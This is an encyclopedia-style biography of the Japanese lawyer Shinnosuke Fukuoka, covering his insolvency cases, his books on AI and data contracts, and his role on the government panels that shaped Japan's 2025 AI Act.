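# Shinnosuke Fukuoka: career and work in Japanese AI and data law

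## Education, legal career and practice

Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡真之介) is a Japanese lawyer and a partner in the Tokyo office of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. His practice covers corporate insolvency, mergers and acquisitions, disputes and the law of new technology. He has published on AI law since 2017, and since 2018 he has sat on government panels that advise on AI policy. English-language sources sometimes call him Shin Fukuoka.

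Nishimura & Asahi is one of the largest law firms in Japan. In its chapter for Chambers' practitioner guide *Insolvency 2025* (2025), the firm said it had more than 850 lawyers, about 50 of them in restructuring and insolvency. Lawyers at a firm of that size work in teams, so the firm's name on a case is little evidence of how much of the work any one partner did.

A lawyer admitted to practise in Japan is called a bengoshi. A bengoshi may argue in court, negotiate a merger or draft a software contract, as Japan does not divide its lawyers into barristers and solicitors. To qualify, candidates normally pass the national bar examination, complete state-run training and then register with a local bar association.

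Much of Fukuoka's public work on AI has taken place in study groups, which are panels of outside experts that advise on policy but cannot make law. A Japanese ministry or the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, convenes them. Their work often feeds into soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty of their own. Departing from a guideline is not in itself illegal, but companies are still bound by the ordinary rules on contracts, privacy and compensation for harm. Soft law matters a good deal in this field because Japan has no statute that comprehensively regulates the development and use of AI, according to the introduction to an interview in Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1]* (2026). Japan's AI Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, is a law to promote AI research, development and use.

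### Education and early career

Fukuoka earned an LL.B. from the University of Tokyo in 1996 and an LL.M. from Duke University in 2006, according to his current profile at Nishimura & Asahi. An older version of the firm's profile gives the years of his posts. He worked at Nakajima Transactional Law Office from 1998 to 2001. After Duke, he worked at Schulte Roth & Zabel in New York (2006–07) and Blake Dawson Waldron, now Ashurst, in Sydney (2007–08). Lawyers at large Tokyo firms often spend a few years abroad in mid-career, first at a law school and then at a firm. He was a visiting professor at Osaka University Law School from 2014 to 2015.

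The same dates appear in the International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for a conference in Tokyo in early 2019, where Fukuoka gave opening remarks. This only weakly supports the dates, because speakers usually supply their own biographies and both versions probably come from Fukuoka or the firm.

Neither biography gives the year in which Fukuoka qualified as a bengoshi, joined Nishimura & Asahi or became a partner, nor does any other source found. The two years between his Tokyo degree and his first law firm would fit the two-year training that new lawyers then had to complete. That would put his admission at about 1998, though this is only an inference from the dates.

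The date Fukuoka joined Nishimura & Asahi is unclear because both biographies have a gap from 2001 to 2006. *Insolvency proceeding of The Taisei Fire & Marine Insurance Co., Ltd*, an undated case page from the firm, lists him among the lawyers. Taisei, a Japanese insurer, collapsed in November 2001. If Fukuoka worked on the case from the start, he moved to the firm almost directly from Nakajima, but the page doesn't describe what each lawyer did or when.

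Fukuoka was probably a partner at Nishimura & Asahi by 2018, the year the firm gives for two cases in which it describes him as one. He is not listed as a new partner in the firm's *Notice of our new partners* (2013) or *Notice of the appointment of our new partners* (2016), which rules out only promotions on 1 January 2013 and 1 January 2016.

### Insolvency work

Japanese law offers a failing company several court procedures. Bankruptcy (hasan) ends the business, and a trustee sells what is left and divides the money among the creditors. Corporate reorganisation and civil rehabilitation are meant to keep the business running under a plan that reduces or reschedules its debts. In corporate reorganisation a trustee appointed by the court normally takes over the company, while in civil rehabilitation the existing management usually stays.

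Debtor's counsel acts for the company that cannot pay. Nishimura & Asahi's *会社更生 / 民事再生* ("Corporate reorganisation / civil rehabilitation") describes what the job involves. Lawyers study the company's finances, choose the procedure and check that there is enough cash to keep trading. They prepare answers for suppliers, staff and the press, and try to prevent confusion at the company's sites in the first days after the filing. Later they look for a sponsor willing to put in money, draft the plan and persuade the creditors to accept it.

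Creditor's counsel represents those the company owes money. The lawyer proves the client's claim, negotiates with the trustee or the debtor's lawyers, and opposes a plan or procedure that would leave the client with too little.

According to Nishimura & Asahi, Fukuoka represented the debtor in the insolvency cases of Japan Airlines, the country's former flag carrier, and Daiichi Chuo Kisen Kaisha, a shipping company. He acted for creditors in the cases of Elpida, a maker of memory chips, Takefuji, a consumer lender, and Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange. The firm describes his insolvency practice as focused on cross-border cases, in which assets, creditors or court proceedings are in more than one country. The failure of a shipping line is a typical example, since its vessels may be in foreign ports, where creditors can try to seize them.

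The bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, at one time the largest in the world, collapsed in February 2014 and went into liquidation. Nishimura & Asahi represented several creditors and filed for the exchange's involuntary civil rehabilitation, meaning that the creditors applied rather than the company. The firm obtained an order in the Tokyo District Court halting the liquidation in favour of civil rehabilitation.

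The choice of procedure mattered because Japanese bankruptcy law converts non-monetary claims into yen at their value on the day the proceedings open. Bitcoin had risen steeply since 2014, so in a liquidation the customers stood to recover the old yen value of their coins, and any surplus would have gone to the exchange's shareholders. Civil rehabilitation allowed a plan that paid customers in bitcoin.

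The firm calls the outcome a victory for creditors and names Fukuoka, Yuri Sugano and Kazuki Takada as the partners leading the team, but does not say what each contributed. Fukuoka and Hiroyuki Takahashi led the team for the creditors in a smaller matter, the bankruptcy of the telecommunications company Yozan, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *Yozan Inc*, which also does not specify their individual contributions.

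Alongside the cases came a run of posts in professional bodies. The older profile from Nishimura & Asahi has four that began in 2013:

- vice-president of the bankruptcy law division in the legal studies department of the Daini Tokyo Bar Association, one of the capital's three bar associations
- board member of the Japanese Federation of Insolvency Professionals
- member of the secretariat of the East Asian Association of Insolvency & Restructuring
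- member of the International Insolvency Institute

Fukuoka then joined the insolvency section of the International Bar Association in 2014. These posts show that Fukuoka was active among insolvency lawyers at home and abroad, though a seat on a board normally involves more than membership of a section.

Fukuoka is also the only named author of a book on the United States Bankruptcy Code, whose second edition came out in 2017 (Nishimura & Asahi, *An Overview of the United States Bankruptcy Code (Second Edition)*). In September of that year, he and Takahiro Kato published an article in *Insolvency and Restructuring International* on how the first major reform of Japan's Civil Code in 120 years would affect creditors' rights (Nishimura & Asahi, *The drastic reform of the Japanese Civil Code for the first time*, 2017).

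### The turn towards AI

The evidence mostly suggests that Fukuoka's insolvency and AI work overlapped. Among his dated posts, the insolvency roles begin in 2013 and 2014, and the AI roles begin in 2018 with a Cabinet Office committee on principles for AI. The first book, Nishimura & Asahi's *Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), came out a little earlier, in April 2017. These dates could suggest a move from insolvency to AI, but they show only when he started each kind of work, not whether he stopped any.

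The first AI book, the new edition of the bankruptcy book and the article on creditors' rights all appeared in 2017. Nishimura & Asahi's list of restructuring cases dates both Mt. Gox and Yozan to 2018, the year of the first AI panel. The older profile gives no end date for the insolvency posts of 2013 or the Bar Association membership of 2014. The current profile also includes an insolvency post missing from the older one, secretary of the Insolvency Law Review Committee of the Japan Federation of Bar Associations. The older list runs to 2022, and the current one, which appears to run from newest to oldest, places the post among the recent AI panels. Fukuoka therefore seems to have taken on new insolvency committee work well after the AI appointments began.

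Fukuoka's AI work has grown. Of the 24 entries under professional experience on his current profile, three are law firms, one is the Osaka professorship and six are insolvency posts. Most of the remaining 14 are panels on AI and data. In October 2025, Nishimura & Asahi announced his appointment to the government's AI strategy panel in *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as member of the Cabinet Office's Expert Panel* (2025). Two months later, he and Gai Matsushita published a revised edition of their book on generative AI, which the firm announced in *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* (2025).

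The count exaggerates the shift, though, because ministries tend to set up a new panel for each question. Several of Fukuoka's panels lasted only a year or two, yet each counts as much as a decade-long seat on an insolvency board. The count also doesn't reflect working time. A study group may meet for a few hours a month, while a large reorganisation can take up nearly all of its lawyers' time for weeks.

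The share of Fukuoka's working time that goes to AI clients would be a better test, but the firm does not publish it. Its profile of him, as of February 2026, is unclear even about which area is his main one. The summary at the top begins with restructuring and insolvency, then mentions mergers, disputes and general corporate cases, and adds that he "also has expertise in laws related to new technology". The longer description below it goes through his practice areas and lists AI first, ahead of corporate work and insolvency.

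Parts of the text are also old. Both versions of the profile introduce the Japan Airlines and Daiichi Chuo Kisen cases with the words "Most recently", although Japan Airlines filed in 2010 and Daiichi Chuo Kisen in 2015. The more likely explanation is that nobody has rewritten the paragraph, because the AI paragraph is out of date too. It still presents the 2018 Cabinet Office committee as a current post and leaves out the newer panels listed further down the page. But Fukuoka may also have had no insolvency case of similar size since those two, which would support the idea of a move to AI.

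Fukuoka's biographies also vary by audience. The one the International Bar Association used in early 2019 lists his Tokyo and Duke degrees, the foreign firms and all his insolvency posts. It does not mention AI, although by then he had joined the Cabinet Office committee and published a book on the subject.

Outside sources offer little information on the practice. The Legal 500 directory's entry on the firm's restructuring team, archived in April 2025, highlights Sugano, Kenichi Minami and Kentaro Yokoyama but does not mention Fukuoka. This is consistent with him becoming less prominent in insolvency, but it is weak evidence because the entry names only three people from a team of about 50.

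Law firms write profiles to attract clients, so the profiles are a poor source on the quality or influence of a lawyer's work. They are a reasonable source for degrees, posts, dates and case names, because a false entry would be easy to expose and would embarrass the firm. Fukuoka's firm is well placed to know that he led a team for the Mt. Gox creditors. But only the clients, the opposing lawyers or the court could judge how much he contributed to the result, and the firm's pages don't include their assessments.

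No interview or preface has been found in which Fukuoka explains why he turned to AI. Nothing in the sources connects his interest in AI with the Mt. Gox case, although it was an insolvency case about a digital asset. The dates also suggest that the case did not lead him to AI, since his first AI book appeared in April 2017 and the firm dates its success for the creditors to 2018, though he may have worked on the case earlier.

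## Books, articles and lectures on AI and data law

Since 2017, Fukuoka has been credited on at least eleven books about AI, data and related technology, not counting new editions. He wrote most of them with other lawyers, so they show the subjects he has worked on more clearly than his own opinions, which are easier to find in a few newsletters and lecture slides under his name.

### The books

The earliest book, *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* (2017), is a guide for companies adopting AI, big data or the Internet of Things, the network of machines and everyday objects that collect and exchange data. Fukuoka edited the book and co-wrote it with Hiroshi Kuwata and Megumi Ryoya. The second edition, *IoT・AIの法律と戦略 第2版*, came out in 2019.

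Fukuoka's general book on AI law first appeared in 2018 as *AIの法律と論点* ("Artificial Intelligence: Law and Issues"). A revised version, *AIの法律*, followed in November 2020. Japan's National Diet Library lists Fukuoka as its editor. The firm's English page for what is evidently the same book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2020), lists eleven co-authors, with Kaku Hirao first and Fukuoka second.

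Three of Fukuoka's books deal mainly with contracts. He and Hidetoshi Matsumura wrote *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice* and the 565-page *データの法律と契約 第2版* (2021), which the firm calls *Data Contract Law (Second Edition)* in English. The firm names no co-author for the third book, *The law relating to AI development and points for contract drafting*, and the book's page gives no date.

The range of Fukuoka's publications widened from 2022. His lecture slides *AIのガバナンス* ("AI Governance", 2024) list his recent books, including a textbook on AI and data ethics and *Legal Issues in AI Profiling*. Profiling means using personal data to infer things about people, such as their health or whether they will repay a loan.

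Fukuoka and Gai Matsushita wrote *生成AIの法的リスクと対策* (2023) for business readers. It covers the risk of infringing copyright, privacy, portrait rights and trade secrets with generative AI. The expanded edition, *生成AIの法的リスクと対策 増補改訂版* (2025), also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its basic chapters discuss the risks of training a model separately from those of using one.

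Fukuoka and Yusuke Motoyanagi also wrote *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Structure and Laws*, about organisations that run partly on blockchain software. He was one of three lawyers from the firm who contributed to *Understanding Intellectual Property Law*. In 2025 he and Masaya Sasaki published *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*.

The table leaves out the Japanese title where only the firm's English page is available. A dash marks a missing detail.

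| Date | Title | Publisher | Named with Fukuoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017; 2nd ed. March 2019 | *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* (Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence) | Shojihomu | Hiroshi Kuwata, Megumi Ryoya |
| October 2019 | *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice* | Shojihomu | Hidetoshi Matsumura |
| November 2020 | *AIの法律* (Artificial Intelligence and the Law) | Shojihomu | Kaku Hirao and nine others |
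| December 2021 | *データの法律と契約 第2版* (Data Contract Law, 2nd ed.) | Shojihomu | Hidetoshi Matsumura |
| 2022 | *AI・データ倫理の教科書* (textbook on AI and data ethics) | – | – |
| 2023 | *AIプロファイリングの法律問題* (*Legal Issues in AI Profiling*) | Shojihomu | Co-authors not named |
| October 2023; expanded ed. December 2025 | *生成AIの法的リスクと対策* (Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI) | Nikkei BP | Gai Matsushita |
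| 2024 | *DAOの仕組みと法律* (*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Structure and Laws*) | Shojihomu | Yusuke Motoyanagi |
| December 2024 | *Understanding Intellectual Property Law* (contribution) | Yuhikaku | Toshihiko Hamano, Gai Matsushita |
| August 2025 | *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* | Shojihomu | Masaya Sasaki |
| Undated | *The law relating to AI development and points for contract drafting* | Seibunsha | None |

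Because these books were written jointly, a chapter is evidence of Fukuoka's own view only if he signed it or the book attributes it to him. Editing the book isn't enough, because an editor can include a chapter without agreeing with all of it. The copyright book also contains an interview with Makiko Takabe, a former senior judge, whose answers should be attributed to Takabe.

### Why the use of data depends on contracts

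Under Japan's Civil Code, a person can own only "things", which the code defines as tangible objects. Data is intangible, so nobody can own it in that sense. The rules of ownership would also fit data badly, because two companies can use copies of the same data at once without depriving each other of anything.

The owner of a stolen machine can demand it back from whoever has it, without a contract or proof that the holder was at fault. A company that holds data has no such right, as the lawyer Kazuhiro Iwatani (2019) explained in *データ・AIに関する契約と改正不正競争防止法* ("Contracts on data and AI and the amended Unfair Competition Prevention Act"). Anyone with access to the data is in principle free to use it.

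The data holder can keep others out by technical means or with the help of laws against improper access. Otherwise, it needs a contract with each person it lets in, specifying the data and what that person may do with it. According to Iwatani, Japanese lawyers use "data ownership" to mean either lawful access to data together with control over its use, or rights created by contract.

In a newsletter on Japanese data law, Nishimura & Asahi (2019) described the rules as a patchwork. Copyright law covers data that is a creative work, unfair competition law protects trade secrets, and privacy law restricts the use of personal information. A machine's temperature readings are neither creative nor personal, so a company that wants to control them must rely mostly on secrecy and contracts.

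However, contracts bind only the parties. If a customer passes the readings to a competitor, the supplier can sue the customer for breach but has no contract with the competitor. An amendment to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, in force since 2019, partly fills this gap. It protects data that a company supplies to selected users under access controls, even when the data is not secret enough to be a trade secret.

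### The METI contract guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* in June 2018. The guidelines are soft law, and companies may agree on different terms. One part covers data and the other covers AI. METI wanted companies to share more data but recognised that many held back for fear of leaks and misuse.

A data contract sets out who may use, share and profit from data, and on what conditions. METI distinguishes three types. In a data provision contract, a company that already holds data supplies it to another. A data creation contract covers data that several parties, such as the maker and the user of a machine with sensors, will help to produce. In a data sharing contract, many companies pool their data on a platform under common rules.

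The creation type, in which two companies produce the data together, tends to cause the most difficulty because neither is the obvious holder and each may think its own contribution matters more. A company that already has the data, by contrast, can refuse to hand it over until the terms suit it.

The AI part starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. A customer ordering a payroll program can specify in advance what it must do. Nobody can promise how accurate an AI model will be before testing the data, so METI recommends developing it in stages:

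- **Assessment:** the developer looks at a small sample of data, usually under a confidentiality agreement, to judge whether the project is feasible.
- **Proof of concept:** the developer trains a trial model to see whether it can reach a useful accuracy.
- **Development:** the developer builds the model that the customer will use.
- **Additional training:** the developer updates the model with new data after delivery.

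Each stage has its own contract, so the customer can stop after a failed trial without paying for the whole system. Under a contract for completed work, the developer owes a result. METI considers a contract for skilled services a better fit for most AI development, because it requires the developer to work competently but not to guarantee the result.

METI also treats the materials of a project separately. Raw data comes from sensors or records. Training data is raw data that people have cleaned, converted and often labelled so that a program can learn from it. A trained model is the AI program that results from training, and it usually contains no readable copy of the data. Different parties may have done the work on each, so a single clause giving "all rights" to the customer or the developer can easily produce a bad deal. METI advises the parties to negotiate the conditions of use for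 each item and worry less about who owns it.

*AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* came out in December 2019. According to its revision history, METI updated the data part mainly to reflect the new protection for data supplied to selected users.

Fukuoka's role in the guidelines is unclear. Nishimura & Asahi announced his seat on METI's review committee in *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as a Committee Member of the Ministry of Economy*, dated 24 July 2018, about a month after the first edition of the guidelines came out.

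The committee's work began well before the notice. Keiji Tonomura, a partner at another large Tokyo firm, joined its working group in January 2018, according to Chambers' *About Keiji Tonomura*. Matsushita, Fukuoka's co-author on generative AI, was on the team that drafted the June 2018 guidelines, according to Nishimura & Asahi.

The firm may have announced Fukuoka's seat late, or he may have joined after the first edition, in which case he could have influenced only the 2019 revision. His biographies do not settle the question. His current profile at Nishimura & Asahi mentions the seat in the description of his practice but not in the list of posts, and his slides of February 2024 still present it as current. The seat shows that METI wanted his advice on AI and data contracts, but it is not good evidence that he helped to write the 2018 text.

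His profile also lists him as "Secretariat" for a Japan Patent Office survey on contract guidelines for AI and other fields. The survey was intended to promote open innovation, or joint development between a company and outside partners. The Patent Office and its parent ministry, METI, published their first model contracts for startups and larger companies in 2020 and added a set for AI in 2021.

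Model contracts are more specific than guidelines because they provide clauses that companies can copy and adapt. The AI set covers confidentiality, the proof of concept, joint research and the later use of the product. A secretariat normally organises meetings, does research and prepares drafts, but the profile doesn't give the dates of Fukuoka's work or the documents it produced, and it is unknown how many of the clauses, if any, he wrote.

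### An example: a model that detects faults

Suppose a factory wants early warning of breakdowns in its metal presses. It has two years of vibration and temperature readings, and it hires a developer to train a fault-detection model on them.

The factory can control the raw readings while they stay on its own servers. Once the developer has a copy, the factory has to rely mainly on the contract, which should identify the data, limit its use to the project, forbid disclosure and specify whether the developer must delete its copy at the end.

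The training data is harder to divide because the developer cleaned the readings and the factory's engineers marked the ones that came shortly before a breakdown. The contract could let the developer reuse the labelled examples in other projects after removing anything that reveals the factory's output or customers. If the factory objects to any reuse, it can expect to pay more, because the developer would have to create new training data for its next client.

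Both sides also want the model. The developer hopes to sell it to other factories, and the factory does not want its rivals to benefit from its breakdowns. A clause that makes the factory the "owner" would leave questions open, such as whether the developer must hand over the software needed to retrain the model. More useful terms might let the factory run the model at all its plants and have another company retrain it. The developer could sell the model elsewhere, but would have to wait three years before selling it to the factory's direct competitors.

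A failure of the model can also cause a loss. For example, it might miss a fault that stops the production line, at a cost of ¥100 million. The cause could be poor training, a broken sensor or a change in the machines since the data was collected. An operator may also have ignored an alarm.

The contract can make the dispute easier to resolve by setting an accuracy test before delivery and specifying who must monitor and retrain the model afterwards. It can also cap the developer's liability. If the cap equals a fee of ¥30 million, the factory would bear at least ¥70 million of the loss even if the developer was at fault.

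A cap in the contract would not bind an injured worker who never signed it. The worker's claim would fall under the ordinary law on compensation for harm, on which METI issued guidance in April 2026. PwC Legal Japan's *AI エージェント利用者に求められる AI ガバナンス* (2026) explains that the traditional focus on human decisions does not fully capture the risks of AI whose judgement people are meant to rely on. If the factory had stopped its manual inspections because it trusted the model, a court would probably ask how it had controlled the risk of a missed fault.

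The AI contract checklist in Fukuoka's 2024 slides covers many of the same points. It includes the ownership and use of intellectual property, whether another company may train its AI on the data, confidentiality, exclusions of liability and compensation.

### Lectures and signed newsletters

In the 2024 lecture, Fukuoka treated contracts as one of several tools of AI governance, alongside legal compliance and internal rules. He pointed out that legal questions about AI often have no clear answer, and that legal risk is only one of the risks a business faces. He recommended stronger safeguards where the risk is greater. He also suggested that no single tool, such as copyright law, could solve every intellectual property problem, and that the different rules had to work together.

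On 20 June 2025, Fukuoka gave a lecture to third-year students at Ochanomizu University Senior High School. Using generative AI as an example, the students discussed how the law should approach technology and what rules society should make. According to the Nishimura & Asahi notice *Shinnosuke Fukuoka Visits Ochanomizu University Senior High School*, they gained a sense of how hard it is to balance regulation and rights. The notice does not report any opinions Fukuoka expressed.

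His clearest statement on regulation is *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a 2 April newsletter on the bill that became Japan's AI Act. The firm's English page, *Read AI new law* (2025), confirms that he is the only author, and the newsletter states that the views are the writer's own.

Fukuoka read the bill as similar to a "basic law", a type of Japanese statute that sets national policy in a field and leaves most detailed rules to other laws. He therefore thought it natural that the bill contained no penalties, and he rejected the criticism that this would make it ineffective. He argued that AI in healthcare belongs under the law on medicines and medical devices, and AI in cars under the law on road vehicles, because one set of penalties could not suit such different uses. Penalties in a general law might also discourage innovation.

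Fukuoka thought the bill had some force because it gave guidelines a basis in statute and allowed the government to investigate harmful uses of AI. He suggested that the government might even publish the names of companies that behaved badly, and that this could hurt a business more than a small fine. He considered the bill a slight adjustment of Japan's soft-law approach, with less detailed regulation and weaker sanctions than the European Union's AI law.

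The argument depends on the other laws being up to date, and Fukuoka acknowledged that some had fallen behind. It is most convincing for products that already have a regulator, such as cars. A general-purpose chatbot can give medical, financial and legal advice, and his examples do not show which law should apply.

In *AI 規正論*, Fumio Shimpo, a scholar at Keio University, argues that Japan should move away from relying on voluntary compliance alone. He proposes technical standards that would be compulsory in practice, a system for checking that AI products meet them, and a new AI regulation committee, all based in statute. Shimpo was not replying to Fukuoka, and both leave room for voluntary efforts by companies, but they differ on whether AI needs a common system of legal control across industries.

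Later developments support Fukuoka's point about guidelines. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warns companies not to ignore the Act just because it has no penalties, since related guidelines now shape what businesses are expected to do. But the government promised in its July 2026 AI plan to keep reviewing the legal framework, so the dispute over binding rules may return.

A second newsletter, *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI* (Fukuoka and Yamamoto, 2025), applies the idea of risk-based safeguards to banks and other financial institutions. It discusses a paper from Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, which warned of both the risks of AI and the "risk of not taking on challenges", meaning that cautious institutions could fall behind and serve their customers worse.

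Fukuoka and Toshiyuki Yamamoto, a finance lawyer at the firm, recommend building AI checks into institutions' existing controls. Business departments would manage the risks first, with risk and compliance staff overseeing them and internal auditors checking both. One department should coordinate the work. Fukuoka and Yamamoto warn against thick manuals and rigid checklists, which can turn into a formality and distract staff from the actual risk.

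They also acknowledge that banks, which often calculate risk from past data, may have too little history to do so for new uses of AI. They therefore expect institutions to sort AI uses into broad categories, considering whether customers are affected, how sensitive the data is and how closely people supervise the system. Institutions will need to revise these categories as they learn, and good governance does not guarantee that a particular use is legal.

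The English newsletter is more cautious on copyright than *AI利活用における法的リスク管理とガバナンス態勢の構築* (2025), the Japanese version published ten days earlier. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act generally lets developers train AI on protected works without permission. In Japanese, the authors write that this exception probably does not apply when the purpose of training is to reproduce a work's creative expression, while in English they call it "questionable" whether it applies. They note in both versions that scholars disagree.

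Fukuoka had touched on another copyright dispute in his 2024 lecture. A government committee had drafted an interpretation of the law on AI and copyright because there were few court decisions to rely on. A group of copyright researchers feared that people would treat the draft as the only officially approved reading. Fukuoka quoted the researchers alongside the committee's warning that its views could not replace a court's judgment, but he did not take a side in his slides.

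## Membership of government panels on AI

Rosters and attendance lists show which government AI study groups Fukuoka joined, but not what he said there. The minutes of the Expert Panel on AI Strategy are more useful because they summarise each member's remarks under their name.

### Appointments since 2018

Apart from his work on contracts, Fukuoka's main appointments on AI policy are:

- the Cabinet Office council on principles for human-centred AI (2018)
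- METI groups on putting AI, and principles for AI, into practice (2020–22)
- the review committee for the AI Guidelines for Business, non-binding guidance that two ministries first issued in April 2024
- the AI Institutional Study Group, which considered whether Japan needed a law on AI (2024–25)
- METI's study group on civil liability (from August 2025)
- the Expert Panel on AI Strategy (from September 2025)
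- Cabinet Office working groups on guidelines and on human resources

Cabinet Office minutes show that Fukuoka, a member of the 2018 council, attended its meetings on 31 July and 13 December in person. The minutes identify the deputies whom some other members sent. His firm, Nishimura & Asahi, announced one of his METI appointments in an undated notice, *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as a Member of the AI Social Implementation Architecture*.

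The evidence that he belonged to the guidelines committee and the two working groups comes only from his firm. A Cabinet Office briefing paper from April 2026 shows that a working group on human resources met four times in February and March of that year, but the paper does not name the group's members.

The government often appoints the same experts to successive panels. At least five of the 16 people on the 2025 Expert Panel, including Fukuoka, had sat on the 2018 council. His later appointments may therefore partly reflect earlier ones rather than independent judgements of his expertise.

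### The AI Institutional Study Group

The AI Institutional Study Group worked under the AI Strategy Council, the government's main advisory body on AI at the time. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The study group's roster lists 14 members from universities, industry, a consumer organisation and the law. Fukuoka and Keiji Tonomura were the only two from law firms.

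The group met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025. It heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, the delivery company Yamato Transport and the city of Kobe. All the hearings took place between 23 August and 12 September. The group next met on 26 December, when it discussed a draft report.

Officials probably wrote much of the draft between meetings, as is common with Japanese study groups. The text was also nearly settled by the last meeting, a half-hour joint session with the AI Strategy Council, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Fukuoka's membership gave him a chance to influence the report, but it is not evidence that he wrote any particular passage.

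The final version, *中間とりまとめ* ("Interim Report"), came out on 4 February 2025. It cited a survey of 17 countries in which 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. About 77% thought AI needed regulation. Japan was also slow to adopt the technology, with 9.1% of individuals using generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. The report proposed making AI more trustworthy so that more people would be willing to use it.

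It recommended a central body to lead AI policy across ministries and draw up a national strategy. It also recommended giving this body a statutory basis, so that it would have clear authority to ask ministries to cooperate.

The government should also issue guidance based on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort that Japan began in 2023 as chair of the G7. Developers would explain the risks to companies that build services on their models, and those companies would inform users. They would share only what was necessary, to protect business secrets.

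The report also recommended that the government study how companies use AI and investigate serious incidents. The government could then advise the companies involved and warn the public. Officials need information from developers and providers to do this, so the report called for a law allowing the government to ask Japanese and foreign businesses to cooperate.

Medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services would stay under their existing regulators. Fukuoka took a similar position in his newsletter on the AI bill two months later. This suggests he agreed with the report on this point, but not that he proposed it.

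The report also matched the risks of AI with laws that already apply to them. For deepfakes, for example, it cited laws on defamation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It found no existing law that covers the risk of humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people).

### Whether soft law is enough

The study group had to decide how much of this to put into binding law. According to the interim report, penalties make a rule easier to enforce, but lawmakers need time to define exactly what is illegal, and by then the technology may have changed. Guidelines are quicker to update and less likely to hold back new products, but they depend on companies choosing to follow them. A law without penalties falls between the two, because a clear statutory duty can influence companies even without fines.

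The report also argued that Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that strict rules might deter them from useful research. It therefore recommended regulation only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

This argument is weaker for foreign companies, which provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. They may not share the same habits, and Japanese officials have less power over a company with no office in the country. The report proposed explicitly covering foreign businesses and contacting them through any Japanese branches they have. That makes requests easier to deliver, but a company can still refuse.

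The study group's minutes record disagreement over whether soft law is effective against those who ignore it. The minutes do not name the speakers, and speaking order is not a reliable way to identify them, so none of the remarks can be attributed to Fukuoka.

### How the AI Act took up the report

Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said that the government had drawn on the interim report for its AI bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). But the report and the bill may have influenced each other. In December 2024, before the report was final, a government outline of the bill already included a headquarters, a basic plan and duties for businesses, so officials were evidently preparing the bill while the study group was still discussing its recommendations.

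The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It follows the report closely:

- An AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister leads policy across the government. It first met on 12 September 2025.
- The government draws up a basic plan for AI. The Cabinet approved the first one on 23 December 2025.
- Article 13 provides for guidance on the proper development and use of AI.
- Article 16 covers government research and investigations, as well as advice to businesses.
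- Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The argument about soft law continued after the Act passed, this time with the speakers named. In April 2026, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, told the Expert Panel that information gathering under Article 16 was voluntary and asked how the government could make it more effective as AI became part of basic infrastructure. Atsushi Okada, a partner at another large Tokyo law firm, wanted to use the existing Act as fully as possible, including its investigative powers against serious copyright violations (minutes of the fourth meeting).

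Fukuoka did not comment on Article 16 at that meeting, according to the summary. His newsletter from the previous year is better evidence of his opinion on the Act's enforcement.

### The Expert Panel on AI Strategy

The Expert Panel has 16 members: all eight members of the AI Strategy Council, five others, including Fukuoka, from the Institutional Study Group, and three newcomers. Matsuo is again the chair. Minutes are available for five meetings between September 2025 and June 2026, and Fukuoka attended all five in person.

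The panel advises on drafts that officials prepare. At the third meeting, in December 2025, officials presented the basic plan and the guidance under Article 13. Members commented, and the panel left the final wording of both to Matsuo. It did the same in June 2026 with a revised basic plan and a strategy for "vertical AI", meaning AI built for particular industries or public services. These texts therefore cannot be credited to Fukuoka, even where they match something he said.

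The minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, intended to complete the revised plan in early July, and a draft went to the AI Strategy Headquarters that summer. No minutes of a later panel meeting had been found by December 2026.

### What Fukuoka told the panel

The minutes are summaries, so they are good evidence of members' positions but not of their exact words. They show that Fukuoka spoke about many subjects besides law.

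At the first meeting, on 19 September 2025, Fukuoka suggested releasing Japanese language models as open source. He also suggested training models on data from across Asia and reflecting Eastern thought in them, which might help the models spread to other Asian countries. He wanted the basic plan to cover world models, which help robots predict how their surroundings will behave, and AI for anime, manga and games. He recommended treating AI as a partner that creates value with people, and teaching students how to work with it.

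On safety, Fukuoka called for more staff and money for Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body that develops ways to evaluate AI. He thought the panel should discuss certification by independent organisations, which the interim report had also considered. He also suggested changing the law on medical data and adding AI governance to the Corporate Governance Code, which sets standards for listed companies.

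Several of Fukuoka's later remarks were about measuring progress. In November 2025, he warned that numerical targets could take on a life of their own. He preferred indicators that would lead the government to revise a policy when results were poor. To measure how well organisations govern AI, for example, the government could track how many have an AI policy, how many audits they do and how far users trust them.

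At the same meeting, he said that the plan would be more credible if it stated how much Japan would invest and over what period. By December he was more cautious, arguing that figures without evidence would damage trust in the policy, so the government should do the research first and not force a number into the plan. He suggested comparing Japan with Britain, Germany, France and South Korea, because comparisons with the United States and China were unrealistic.

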